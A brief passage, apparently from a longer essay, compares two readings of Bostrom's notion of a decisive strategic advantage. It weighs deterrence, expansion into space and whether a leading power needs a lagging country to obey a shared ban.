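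The first answer fits Bostrom's words better as long as the deterrent lasts. The second is more useful for judging who will shape the long-run future, provided most of that future lies in space and the leader can keep what it claims. The laggard's independence would matter little if the leader mainly wants to build, but it could be decisive if the leader needs every country to obey the same ban.
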